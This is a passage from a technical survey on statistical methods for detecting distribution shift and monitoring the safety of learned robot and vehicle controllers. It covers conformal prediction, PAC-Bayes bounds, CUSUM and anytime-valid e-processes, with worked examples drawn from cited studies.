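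The limit on value at risk is one of the ranked costs, as in Wilks's method. It is the cost at the smallest rank j for which

P(Bin(n, τ) ≤ j − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

For τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is again 59 rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the formula selects the 99th-lowest cost, the same rank as the stricter alarm threshold above.

To bound the mean cost from above, Vincent and colleagues take the sample average, remove a share ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of the weight from the lowest costs, and put it on the highest possible cost. With 100 rollouts and δ = 0.05, ε is 12.2%. If every rollout costs 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.39 with 100 rollouts and 0.31 with 10,000. The highest possible cost must be known, because a rare, enormous cost could be missing from the sample and raise the mean by any amount. The bound on conditional value at risk works the same way within the worst 1 − τ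 of costs. At the 95% level, it takes 600 rollouts to get a bound below the highest possible cost.

In tests on simulated walking and swimming robots with 100 rollouts each, all the limits held at least as often as guaranteed, but the limits on the mean and the conditional value at risk were rather loose.

Choosing between planners weakens the guarantee. If ten planners are equally good and each has a limit with 95% confidence, the lowest of the ten limits has only a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being valid. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by requiring higher confidence for each planner.

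All of this describes costs in the simulator. Vincent and colleagues measure the simulator's mismatch with the world by d, the largest amount by which it overstates the share of rollouts at or below any given cost. With 100 rollouts, the 99th-smallest cost exceeds the true 95% quantile with 96% confidence if the simulator is exact, but the guaranteed confidence falls to 60% if d is 0.03.

An engineer who knows that d is at most 0.03 can restore the guarantee by bounding the simulator's 98% quantile instead of its 95% quantile. This raises the minimum number of rollouts from 59 to 149. If d could be as large as 0.05, the engineer would have to bound the 100% quantile, and no number of rollouts would be enough.

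### Guarantees when conditions change

Robust conformal prediction applies the same remedy to conformal thresholds. It assumes a limit on how far operating conditions can differ from calibration conditions. One measure of this is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If that distance is at most 0.08, a score that exceeds the threshold in 2% of calibration conditions exceeds it in at most 10% of new ones. To keep the rate in operation to at most 10%, an engineer therefore calibrates for 2%, which takes at least 49 runs instead of the 9 needed to calibrate for 10%.

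In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one that assumes no limit. Their monitor predicts a car's path five steps ahead and calculates by how much the car's distance from obstacles will exceed a required minimum. It subtracts a margin for prediction error and raises an alarm if the result is negative. The conformal methods differ in how they set the margin.

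Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts it during operation. The monitor aims for a margin that is too small in a fraction δ of steps. At each step it sets the margin to cover a fraction 1 − δₜ of recent errors, then updates

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the margin turned out too small and 0 otherwise. With the values that Lin and colleagues used, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The long-run share of misses approaches 10% under any change of conditions.

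The guarantee is weak for short runs. Over T steps it allows up to 0.1T + 21 misses, so a run of 200 steps could have 41, all of them just before a crash.

One test used a small simulated car in a corridor with five of its 21 laser range readings missing. Another used a racing car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track and placed it among up to five. In the table, recall is the share of upcoming violations that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

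| How the monitor sets the margin | Missing readings: recall | Missing readings: precision | More vehicles: recall | More vehicles: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Standard conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

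With missing readings, the adaptive margin did no better than the standard one. Lin and colleagues achieved the large gain by training additional predictors on the paths that the original predictor got badly wrong, after which the new conditions were no longer unfamiliar. The robust method's low recall is surprising, because assuming a larger shift should widen the margin and produce more alarms.

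Robust conformal prediction also lost its guarantee in these tests. Lin and colleagues assumed a shift of at most 0.08 for the small car and 0.03 for the racing car, the largest values the method allowed with their calibration data. The shifts they estimated exceeded these limits in every setting. They also exceeded 0.1, above which no margin can keep the share of misses below 10%.

The limit seems hard to know in advance. Vincent and colleagues admit that specifying it may be difficult, and suggest relying on past experience or comparing simulated with real trajectories. Past experience might work for a company that has already moved its cars to a dozen cities and measured the change each time. Comparing trajectories takes a lot of data. An engineer needs about 2,050 real runs under the new conditions to estimate, with 95% confidence, the share of scores below every level to within 0.03.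 With that many runs, recalibrating the threshold directly would be simpler.

The limit is more useful as a design choice. An engineer who sets it at 0.03 accepts a higher threshold and some loss of sensitivity so that a change of that size should not by itself push the false-alarm rate above α. Once the car is driving, the engineer can use the monitor's data to judge whether the road has changed by more than that.

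## Testing for a shift across several deployments

Before retraining a planner or withdrawing the car after a move to a new city, an engineer wants to know whether the planner's average cost has risen. That takes several runs, because one run with a surprisingly high cost doesn't show that the planner does worse there in general. The two cost-based tests that Farid and colleagues tried on the drone in 2021 compare the average cost of n runs in new environments with an upper bound on the policy's expected cost in training conditions.

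### A bound on the training cost

The average cost over the training environments usually underestimates the expected cost, because training selected a policy that does well in those environments. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, which was also the basis for the failure predictor's guarantee, corrects for this by adding a penalty to the average.

Before using any training data, the engineer chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies. For a neural network, this can be a bell curve for each weight. Training moves and reshapes the curves to give the posterior P. The engineer draws one policy π from P and keeps it. The tutorial *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the principle as balancing low training loss against the risk of becoming too specialised to a finite dataset.

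With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments and the policy,

C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³)]/(2m).

C_D(π) is the expected cost in training conditions, C_S(π) is the average cost on the m training environments, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. D₂ is the Rényi divergence, the logarithm of the average of (P(π)/P₀(π))² over policies drawn from the prior. It is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the posterior concentrates on policies that were unlikely under the prior. The bound requires costs between 0 and 1 and at least eight independently drawn training environments. The same argument gives a lower bound, C_S(π) − √R.

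Most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the failure predictor's, cover the average over all policies in P. To compare new costs with such a bound, the robot would have to run many policies in the new place. The version above covers the single policy that the robot uses, but has a larger penalty.

For δ = 0.01, √R is at least 0.033 with 10,000 training environments and at least 0.14 with 500. If the engineer instead measures the finished policy's average cost on the same number of fresh environments, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.015 for 10,000 environments and 0.068 for 500. Fresh environments are therefore the better choice when a simulator can produce them easily. PAC-Bayes is more useful when environments are scarce and training needs all of them.

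### Two detectors and three verdicts

Let C̄ be the upper bound and C_S′ the average cost of the n new runs. The null hypothesis is that the expected cost has not risen. If that is true and the training bound holds, the expected cost in the new place is at most C̄. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by τ or more with probability at most exp(−2nτ²). Therefore

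p ≤ exp(−2nτ²), where τ = max(C_S′ − C̄, 0).

The p-value detector declares a shift when the right-hand side is at most α, for example 0.05. The confidence-interval detector instead estimates how much the cost has risen. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′,

C_D′(π) − C_D(π) ≥ C_S′ − C̄ − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)),

where C_D′(π) is the expected cost in the new place and δ′ is the accepted chance that the new runs are misleadingly costly. This detector declares a shift when the right-hand side is positive.

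Each detector also runs the same test in the opposite direction and returns "not shifted" if the average cost is far enough below the lower bound. If neither test is conclusive, it returns "unknown".

The p-value and confidence-interval detectors use the same rule, since exp(−2nτ²) ≤ α is equivalent to τ ≥ √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). They differ only in how they account for the chance that the training bound is wrong, although Farid and colleagues write that only the confidence-interval detector limits both error rates. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the p-value detector's false-positive rate is at most 6%. The confidence-interval detector lowers this limit to 5% by using δ′ = 0.04, which makes it slightly less sensitive. This probably explains why the p-value detector did marginally better in the experiments.

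A false positive is a verdict of "shifted" when the expected cost has not risen, and a false negative is a verdict of "not shifted" when it has. The designer can set a separate limit on the probability of each error, taken over the random training environments, policy draw and new runs. For a dangerous task, the designer might accept a 90% false-positive limit to get a 10% false-negative limit. Since "unknown" counts as neither error, a detector that always returned it would satisfy both guarantees, so a low false-negative limit doesn't mean that the detector finds most shifts.

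### How many runs a rise in cost takes to detect

The p-value detector needs at least ln(1/α)/(2τ²) runs, so halving τ quadruples the minimum number of runs. Suppose the training bound is 0.1 and α is 0.05. If every new run fails and costs 1, τ is 0.9, and two runs lower the p-value bound to 0.039. If the average cost is only 0.2, τ is 0.1 and the detector needs 150 runs.

The last column of the table applies when each run has a cost of either 0 or 1. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, so the engineer can calculate the p-value exactly.

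| Average cost of the new runs | p-value detector | Confidence-interval detector | Binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 41 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 161 | 40 |

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution of costs between 0 and 1, so it is very conservative for a task that the robot either completes or fails. Eight failures in 40 runs give a binomial p-value of 0.042 but a Hoeffding bound of 0.45. The binomial test is the better choice for such a task.

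The table refers to the observed average, which varies around the expected cost. If the expected cost is 0.2, about half of all batches of 150 runs will average below 0.2, and the test will miss the shift. With pass-or-fail costs, an 80% chance of detection takes roughly 240 runs, and it can take more if the baseline is also uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives about 356 trials per policy to tell a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detection.

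A loose training bound also makes some shifts undetectable. If the policy's expected training cost is 0.03 and the bound is 0.1, the expected cost can triple in deployment without exceeding the bound, and more runs won't reveal the increase.

A verdict of "not shifted" is even harder to reach for a good policy. With a lower bound of 0.05 and δ′ = 0.04, the robot would need 644 runs in a row at zero cost. If the lower bound is zero or negative, the robot can never get this verdict. In the drone simulations, the detector returned "not shifted" for over 95% of test sets where the expected cost was about 0.6 below its training value, but that is a much easier setting. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* puts the lower confidence limit on the success rate at 83.2%, so the failure rate could still be almost 17%.

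### Mugs and bowls

Farid and colleagues tried both detectors on a robot arm that had learned in simulation to pick up 500 different mugs. The arm uses a depth image to choose one grasp. The cost is 0 if the arm lifts the mug 10 centimetres without its palm touching the mug, and 1 otherwise. They reported a bound of 0.1 on the expected training cost, with δ = 0.01.

When bowls replaced the mugs, the detectors declared a shift after four trials in simulation and three on a real arm. Neither detector raised an alarm for new mugs. By the formula, a detection after three or four trials requires at least three failures, so all three trials on the real arm must have failed.

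The result on the real arm doesn't quite fit a bound of 0.1, because the first two failures should already have been enough to detect a shift. With a bound of 0.14, a third would have been necessary. That is also the lowest value the stated formula can give for 500 mugs, as calculated above. The proof allows a tighter version of the formula that could produce the reported 0.1, so anyone reusing these numbers should first work out which version applies.

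A second experiment spread the mugs over a larger area than the 0.1-metre square used in training. In simulation, the detectors declared a shift for squares 0.4 and 0.5 metres across, but on the real arm, with ten mugs per setting, they did so only for 0.5 metres. With ten trials and a bound of 0.1, the p-value detector declares a shift only at five or more failures, and the confidence-interval detector only at six or more. If the arm drops four mugs out of ten, both detectors return "unknown", although this failure rate is four times the guaranteed bound and the binomial p-value is 0.013.

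### Weighting the steps within an episode

These detectors reduce each run to one number and don't account for when the cost arose. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) instead uses the reward at every step. The uniform and partial degradation tests that ran alongside cost ranking on nuPlan come from this paper.

The uniform test gives less weight to steps where the reward normally varies a lot. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. If the reward falls by 1 at both, the total falls by 2, which is a fifth of its standard deviation. If the test divides each reward by its variance before adding them, the weighted total falls by about one of its own standard deviations. The plain average would need about 25 times as many episodes to provide the same evidence.

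Rewards at neighbouring steps are usually correlated, so the full test uses the statistic

s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X,

where X is the list of rewards, Σ is the matrix of their normal variances and covariances, and 1 is a list of ones. A low value of s indicates deterioration. If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the change more often. Without the normal distribution, the test is still at least as powerful as the plain average when the record is long enough. It has no advantage if all steps are equally noisy and uncorrelated.

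The partial test is for changes that affect only some steps. It applies the same transformation to the deviations from the normal rewards, then adds up the results for a chosen share of the steps, starting with the worst.

Greenberg and Mannor tested fixed policies on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run and making a humanoid walk. When they increased the penalty for using force, the weighted tests detected the change every time, usually within a few episodes. The plain average missed it in the pendulum task even at three times the normal penalty.

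The plain average can be better when rewards change in different directions. With a longer pendulum, rewards fell at some steps but rose slightly at the steps with the most weight, and neither weighted test performed well. With a shorter pendulum, the weighted tests detected a deterioration at the heavily weighted steps even when the average reward had risen. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as useful early warning, but under the definition of task-relevant shift it is a false alarm. Only a mixed test, which runs the plain average alongside the partial test and a standard test for any change in the means, worked reasonably well in every scenario.

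To control false alarms, they join randomly chosen normal episodes into long artificial records, run the tests on each record and note its smallest p-value. They set the threshold so that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below it. False-alarm rates in fresh normal runs were close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. The method can detect a change before an episode ends, but it needs enough normal data to estimate Σ. The experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results for the cheetah. Farid and colleagues object that the method offers no statistical guarantee on detection. Their own tests offer a guarantee that holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1, but they use less of the information in each run.

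### What the tests require of the runs

These detectors can raise an alarm only after the robot has produced some of the bad outcomes it is supposed to avoid. If outcomes are scored as pass or fail, the detectors need at least two failures. Graded scores let them use near misses too, but the evidence still takes time to build up. In tests of reinforcement-learning agents, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) found that reward took a median of 184 observation windows to cross its alarm threshold after a disturbance, compared with 42 for a signal computed from individual transitions.

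The new environments also have to be independent draws, and *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. Suppose a delivery robot fails every run on very wet evenings and succeeds on all others, and one evening in ten is very wet. Its expected cost is 0.1. If an engineer does all ten test runs on one very wet evening, the p-value bound is below one in ten million, even though the distribution of environments hasn't shifted. Doing all ten runs on one randomly chosen evening would give this false alarm one time in ten. Ten runs on ten randomly chosen evenings would avoid the problem.

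An average also hides the order of the runs. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, illustrate this with three hypothetical agents that have the same average return of 10. One starts with the highest returns and ends with the lowest, so it is the worst choice for continued use. They recommend tracking performance over time and, if the experimenter introduces the shift on purpose, comparing the agent with an identical one that doesn't experience it.

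Finally, the guarantee holds only when the number of runs is chosen in advance, but the counts of three and four bowls came from checking after every grasp. The extra checks add little risk of a false alarm here because Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative. For an arm that fails 10% of the time, checking the p-value detector after each of ten grasps produces a false alarm in only about 1.4% of cases. But the risk grows with the number of checks, so a monitor that runs indefinitely needs a test designed for repeated checks.

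### Successors that compare two sets of runs

Recent methods often replace the training bound with fresh runs in the old conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that compares the mean scores of two sets of runs and can stop early. Its main purpose is to compare policies, but the paper also lists comparing one policy under two distributions of tasks as a use. The test accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a robot can get partial credit for an unfinished task. In comparisons of policies, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed batch, and up to 50% fewer than early-stopping tests that use only success or failure, the kind described in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). To detect a shift with it, the engineer must still be able to run the robot in the old conditions, which may be impractical once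 the robot has moved to another site.

In simulation, the engineer can run every case twice, with and without the change. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) does this for fourteen robot policies on 8,000 pairs of cases and analyses the results with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If the change has no effect, the failure in such a pair is equally likely to occur with the change or without it. Suppose the outcomes differ in ten pairs, and in nine of them the robot fails with the change. If the change had no effect, at least nine such failures would occur only about 1% of the time.

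*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) extends the training bound to controllers whose costs have no upper limit and whose deployment conditions differ from training by a limited amount. Costs that violated this bound would suggest that conditions had changed by more than that amount. The paper's practical method covers only linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time, which excludes most learned planners.

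Farid and colleagues also suggested using their detectors to train policies that keep working under a wide range of conditions. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, similarly trains a network so that a shift detector finds no change in the network's internal representation of the training data. He gives the example of a warehouse robot whose failure rate stays equally low while the lighting and objects change. An observer who records only successes and failures sees no shift, and there is no task-relevant shift by definition.

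## Monitoring continuously while limiting false alarms

A monitor on a moving car keeps checking for as long as the car drives, so its false alarms accumulate, whereas an engineer testing a robot in a new city can fix the number of runs in advance. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. At ten checks a second, that chance reaches 51% after 14 checks, or 1.4 seconds.

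An engineer who knows how long the drive will last can divide the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of checks. An hour has 36,000 checks, so a 5% chance of a false alarm over the hour leaves about 1.4 in a million for each check. A rank p-value that small requires 719,999 sampled futures. This method also treats each check separately, so a cost that stays moderately high for ten seconds never sets off the alarm.

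### Overlapping horizons

The formula assumes that checks are independent, but successive checks usually share most of their data. With a 4-second horizon and ten checks a second, two neighbouring checks share 39 of their 40 time steps. When the hatchback cuts in, the same hard braking raises the observed cost in up to 40 checks.

This overlap makes the 51% figure too high, since 14 identical checks would give a false alarm only 5% of the time. The overlap is a bigger problem for a monitor that accumulates evidence, because it counts the same cut-in 40 times. Checking once every 4 seconds removes the overlap. To keep the other checks, an engineer can split them among 40 separate tests, each using every 40th check, and divide the acceptable false-alarm probability among the tests. Some dependence between checks remains either way, because a traffic jam lasts much longer than 4 seconds.

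### CUSUM and quickest change detection

CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954, adds up evidence from successive scores. Let f be the probability density of the scores in normal operation and g their density after a change. Starting from W₀ = 0, the monitor computes

Wₜ = max(Wₜ₋₁ + ln(g(xₜ)/f(xₜ)), 0)

and raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold b. A score that is more likely after a change raises W, and one that is more likely in normal operation lowers it. The floor at zero stops a long normal period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to cancel.

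Suppose the scores normally follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a change raises the mean to 1. The logarithm is then x − 0.5, so W tends to fall by 0.5 per check before the change and rise by 0.5 per check after it.

Quickest change detection is the study of how to keep the detection delay short for a given mean time to a false alarm. For CUSUM with independent scores, setting the threshold b to ln γ gives a mean time to a false alarm of at least γ checks. The delay is roughly b divided by the statistic's average rise per check after the change. In the example, a mean time of one hour requires b = 10.5 and gives a delay of about 21 checks, or 2.1 seconds. Extending the mean time to ten hours adds only about half a second. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, about 52 seconds if the mean rises by 0.2 instead of 1.

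Guo, Banerjee and Su, in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied CUSUM to the errors of trajectory predictors. In one run on recorded urban traffic, they altered a vehicle's path from step 490, and the CUSUM statistic W crossed a threshold of 7 at step 507. That threshold guarantees only that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e⁷, or about 1,100 steps.

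They also compared average detection delays, with each method set to the same mean time to a false alarm. CUSUM took 3 steps when f and g were both mixtures of two bell curves, which fitted the errors well, and 8 steps when each was a single bell curve. A test that compared each error with a moving average took 15 steps. The alterations were visually subtle but more than doubled the average prediction error, so these delays apply to large changes in error.

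### A hidden Markov model of normal errors

Normal prediction errors alternate between a low mode and a high mode, so ordinary CUSUM can raise a false alarm during a normal spell in the high mode. Guo and Su therefore describe normal errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode switches at random with fixed probabilities and each mode has its own error distribution.

1. It pairs each error with the one before, so that the data show how errors follow one another as well as how large they are.
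2. It collects the pairs in blocks of 50 steps, about 5 seconds at ten steps a second.
3. It measures the distance D between the pairs in the block and pairs from normal driving. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar pairs are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets.
4. It updates W to max(0, W + D − ζ), where ζ is a fixed offset, and raises an alarm when W exceeds b.

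Unlike ordinary CUSUM, this method needs no model of the errors after a change. With a suitable offset, the upper bound on the detection delay grows linearly with b, while the guaranteed mean time to a false alarm grows exponentially with b, so the trade-off is as favourable as before.

Guo and Su tested the detector on three driving datasets, moving recorded paths by up to a metre. Its AUROC was 0.93 on highways, 0.89 in mixed urban traffic and 0.84 in dense urban traffic, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for the best earlier CUSUM method. It detected changes 15% to 35% sooner at the same mean time to a false alarm. But at a threshold that caught 95% of the altered data, it flagged 24% to 39% of the normal data.

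Their offset ζ probably needs adjusting for real use. They set it to the average D of normal blocks, so W does not tend to fall in normal traffic, and chance fluctuations can carry it over the threshold fairly soon. A higher offset prevents this but makes the detector miss changes that raise D only slightly.

Both detectors monitor displacement error, so they would also react when the hatchback harmlessly moves away. An engineer could feed them the observed cost minus the average predicted cost instead, but neither paper tests this.

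### Betting against the model

A monitor with a long mean time to a false alarm will still raise one eventually. An e-process limits the probability of ever raising one, and is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Imagine a gambler who doubts the planner's model and starts with a wealth of 1. Before each check, the gambler stakes everything on a bet that multiplies the wealth by a factor e, which depends on the result and is never negative. The bet is fair if the expected value of e, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 when the model is correct. After t checks the wealth is

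Mₜ = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₜ.

If the model is correct, no strategy can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1, no matter when the gambler stops. If the model is wrong, a gambler who bets on the right outcomes can become rich, so high wealth is evidence against the model.

Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms. If the model is correct,

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any time) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose α = 0.05 and the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If this happens with probability q, the expected wealth at the end is at least 20q. It can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long the car drives. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid. It doesn't require independent results, but each bet must be fair given the past, and the gambler must choose it before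 seeing the result. Overlapping horizons violate this last condition, because the gambler has already seen part of the result when choosing the bet.

CUSUM can also be described as betting. The ratio g/f is the payoff of a fair bet, because its average is 1 when the scores come from f. W is the logarithm of the wealth of a gambler who receives a free top-up to 1 whenever the wealth drops below 1. Because of these top-ups, the wealth eventually reaches 20 even when the scores come from f. With the same threshold, b = ln 20, CUSUM guarantees only that the mean time to a false alarm is at least 20 checks, or two seconds.

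### What a p-value is worth

To use a p-value in an e-process, the monitor has to convert it into a factor. One valid conversion is e = 0.5/√p. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average of this factor is 1.

| p-value | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 1/60 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 1.00 | 0.5 |

Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 25, which crosses the limit of 20 for α = 0.05. With 59 sampled futures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/60, which multiplies the wealth by 3.9. Two of these in a row raise it from 1 to only 15 and three raise it to 58, so the alarm needs three. With 79 sampled futures, two of the smallest possible p-values in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

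Another bet can reach the alarm threshold in two observations with 59 samples. It multiplies the wealth by 6.9 if the observed cost is above every sample and by 0.9 otherwise. The bet is fair because, when the model is correct, the first outcome has probability 1/60 and the expected multiplier is 6.9/60 + 0.9 × 59/60 = 1. It yields less wealth than the conversion when costs are high but do not exceed every sample.

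These counts assume that the wealth is still 1 when the abnormal behaviour starts. With 59 samples and the conversion above, a typical normal check multiplies the wealth by about 0.8. After ten normal checks, it takes about four extreme observations in a row to raise the alarm. After a minute of normal driving, it takes about 100, which is ten seconds of observations. A monitor for long drives therefore needs a better betting strategy.

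### Testing a set of models

The p-value also tests whether the predicted distribution is exactly right. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) that a model learned from finite data is almost certainly not exactly right. An alarm against a single learned model is therefore uninformative, because the engineer already knew the model was at least slightly wrong.

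Some methods test a set of models rather than a single one. For each situation, the set contains a range of plausible probabilities, and a bet counts as fair only if the expected factor by which it multiplies wealth is at most 1 under all of them. High wealth is then evidence that the truth lies outside the set.

The running example is a simulated agent that moves left or right along a line. Each move succeeds with probability 0.75 in the original model, and the set allows probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85. Wind then raises the success rate of moves to the right to 0.95. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails is fair, because its expected factor within the set is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, a gambler who keeps making this bet reaches a wealth of 20 after about 67 moves to the right. A bet that multiplies the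 wealth by 1/0.85 for a success and by 0 for a failure is also fair and has a higher expected factor in the wind, but the first failure leaves the gambler with nothing.

The monitor doesn't know the wind in advance and has to learn which bets work. Kurečka and colleagues have it run 300 betting rules at once and average their wealth. The average is still a fair game, and the most successful rules soon account for most of it. When the agent tried to go left 90% of the time, a monitor that knew the true probabilities needed about 130 steps on average. One that learned separately for each position and move needed about 2,100, and one that used the agent's coordinates to combine evidence from different positions needed about 350.

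The method was tested on 925 cases, each with 300 simulated runs of 10,000 steps. In all 148 cases where the set contained the true probabilities, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In the other cases, a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The method missed 5.0% of these, while two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. The theory covers systems with finitely many states, so a planner's continuous positions and speeds would first have to be grouped into categories.

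A cost monitor can sort costs into two categories, above and below the predicted 95% quantile. Suppose an engineer accepts a predictor as long as at most 10% of observed costs exceed that quantile. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 3 when a cost exceeds the quantile and by 7/9 otherwise has no expected gain at any rate up to 10%. At a true rate of 8%, the wealth tends to shrink. If a change raises the rate to 40%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about ten checks. However, the 10% limit has to hold in every situation. If 30% of costs exceed the quantile in normal traffic jams, a long jam will set off the alarm even though the average over the whole drive is below 10%.

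### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

A fair bet can also be made without a p-value. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) bet against a safety proof in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that doesn't rise from one step to the next. Under these conditions, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀). If B is a neural network trained on simulations, its expected value may rise in the real world, in which case this limit no longer holds.

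The monitor uses the factor

eₜ₊₁ = 1 + λₜ(B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)).

If B rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and λ is 5, the wealth grows by half. The monitor sets λ from recent changes in B, and sets it to zero while B has been falling. It keeps λ at or below 1/B(xₜ) so that the wealth can't become negative.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 5%. With valid certificates, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. With invalid ones, about 80% of starting states had alarm rates above 5%. In one system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs set off the alarm, although no run became unsafe. Those alarms were correct because the certificate was invalid, but a passenger would have considered them false.

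The same study also tested a robot arm whose learned policy takes camera images and written instructions. The arm left the safe region in 83 of 180 runs with faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push. Stopping the arm at the alarm reduced this to 19 runs, and no run without a fault set off an alarm. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. Stopping did not help the faulty arm finish the task, which it completed in 12 runs without the monitor and 10 with it.

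Cao and colleagues got these results by lowering the threshold early in each run from 10 to about 3.7, which raised the guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 27% per run. When the threshold stayed at 10 throughout, 40 runs became unsafe instead of 19.

The wealth restarts at 1 in every run, so the limit applies to each run separately. For a 5% limit over 100 runs together, the engineer would have to divide α by 100, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000.

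### Changes after a long normal period

Restarting the wealth for each run prevents large losses only if the runs are short. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) monitor a broader class of certificates in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. In their example, a robot that sometimes slips backwards on its way to a target takes about 600 steps on level ground, where the model is right, before it reaches a slope that the model omits. They found that favouring recent observations and nearby states when choosing bets improved the detection of such local errors.

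*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses how conformal martingales handle late changes. Conformal martingales are e-processes that bet on the rank of each new score among earlier scores, so they need no predicted distribution. The standard version uses all earlier scores, so those from after a change contaminate the comparison. Suppose 100 normal scores precede a change that makes every score higher. The first changed score ranks above all the others, which gives it a p-value of 1/101. By the hundredth changed score, about half of the changed scores are higher than a typical new one, so the average p-value has risen to about 0.25, which the conversion above turns into a factor of 1.

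A conditional conformal martingale avoids this by comparing every new score with a fixed set of normal scores. Because a finite set represents normal operation imperfectly, a gambler could profit even without a change, so the method applies a penalty to each bet. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the penalty, the average rank has to move from 0.50 to beyond about 0.54 before the gambler can expect to profit. If α is also 5%, the total false-alarm probability is at most 9.75%, which allows for the chance that the penalty is too small for the reference set.

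To prepare for a late change, Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler doesn't bet until their starting time, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total wealth.

In their tests, an earlier conditional method detected a change of one standard deviation after 24 observations when the change was present from the start, but took 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. The new method's delay on simulated data grew by only 2 to 4 observations each time the normal period became about 2.7 times longer. After 8,000 normal photographs, the new method detected corrupted images in 51 observations and the earlier method in 245. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow somewhat for any monitor that limits the probability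 of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM's delay doesn't grow this way, but it controls only the mean time to a false alarm.

Their guarantee assumes that normal scores are independent draws from one distribution. That is reasonable for photographs in random order but not for costs from successive moments of a drive.

### Alarms in all 135 runs

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what happens when real data break this kind of assumption. They used three pretrained forecasting models and five recorded data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. A small adaptive program corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. A conformal martingale ranked each new correction error among the previous 250 and raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20. Its bets came from the family εp^(ε−1), which includes 0.5/√p as the case ε = 0.5.

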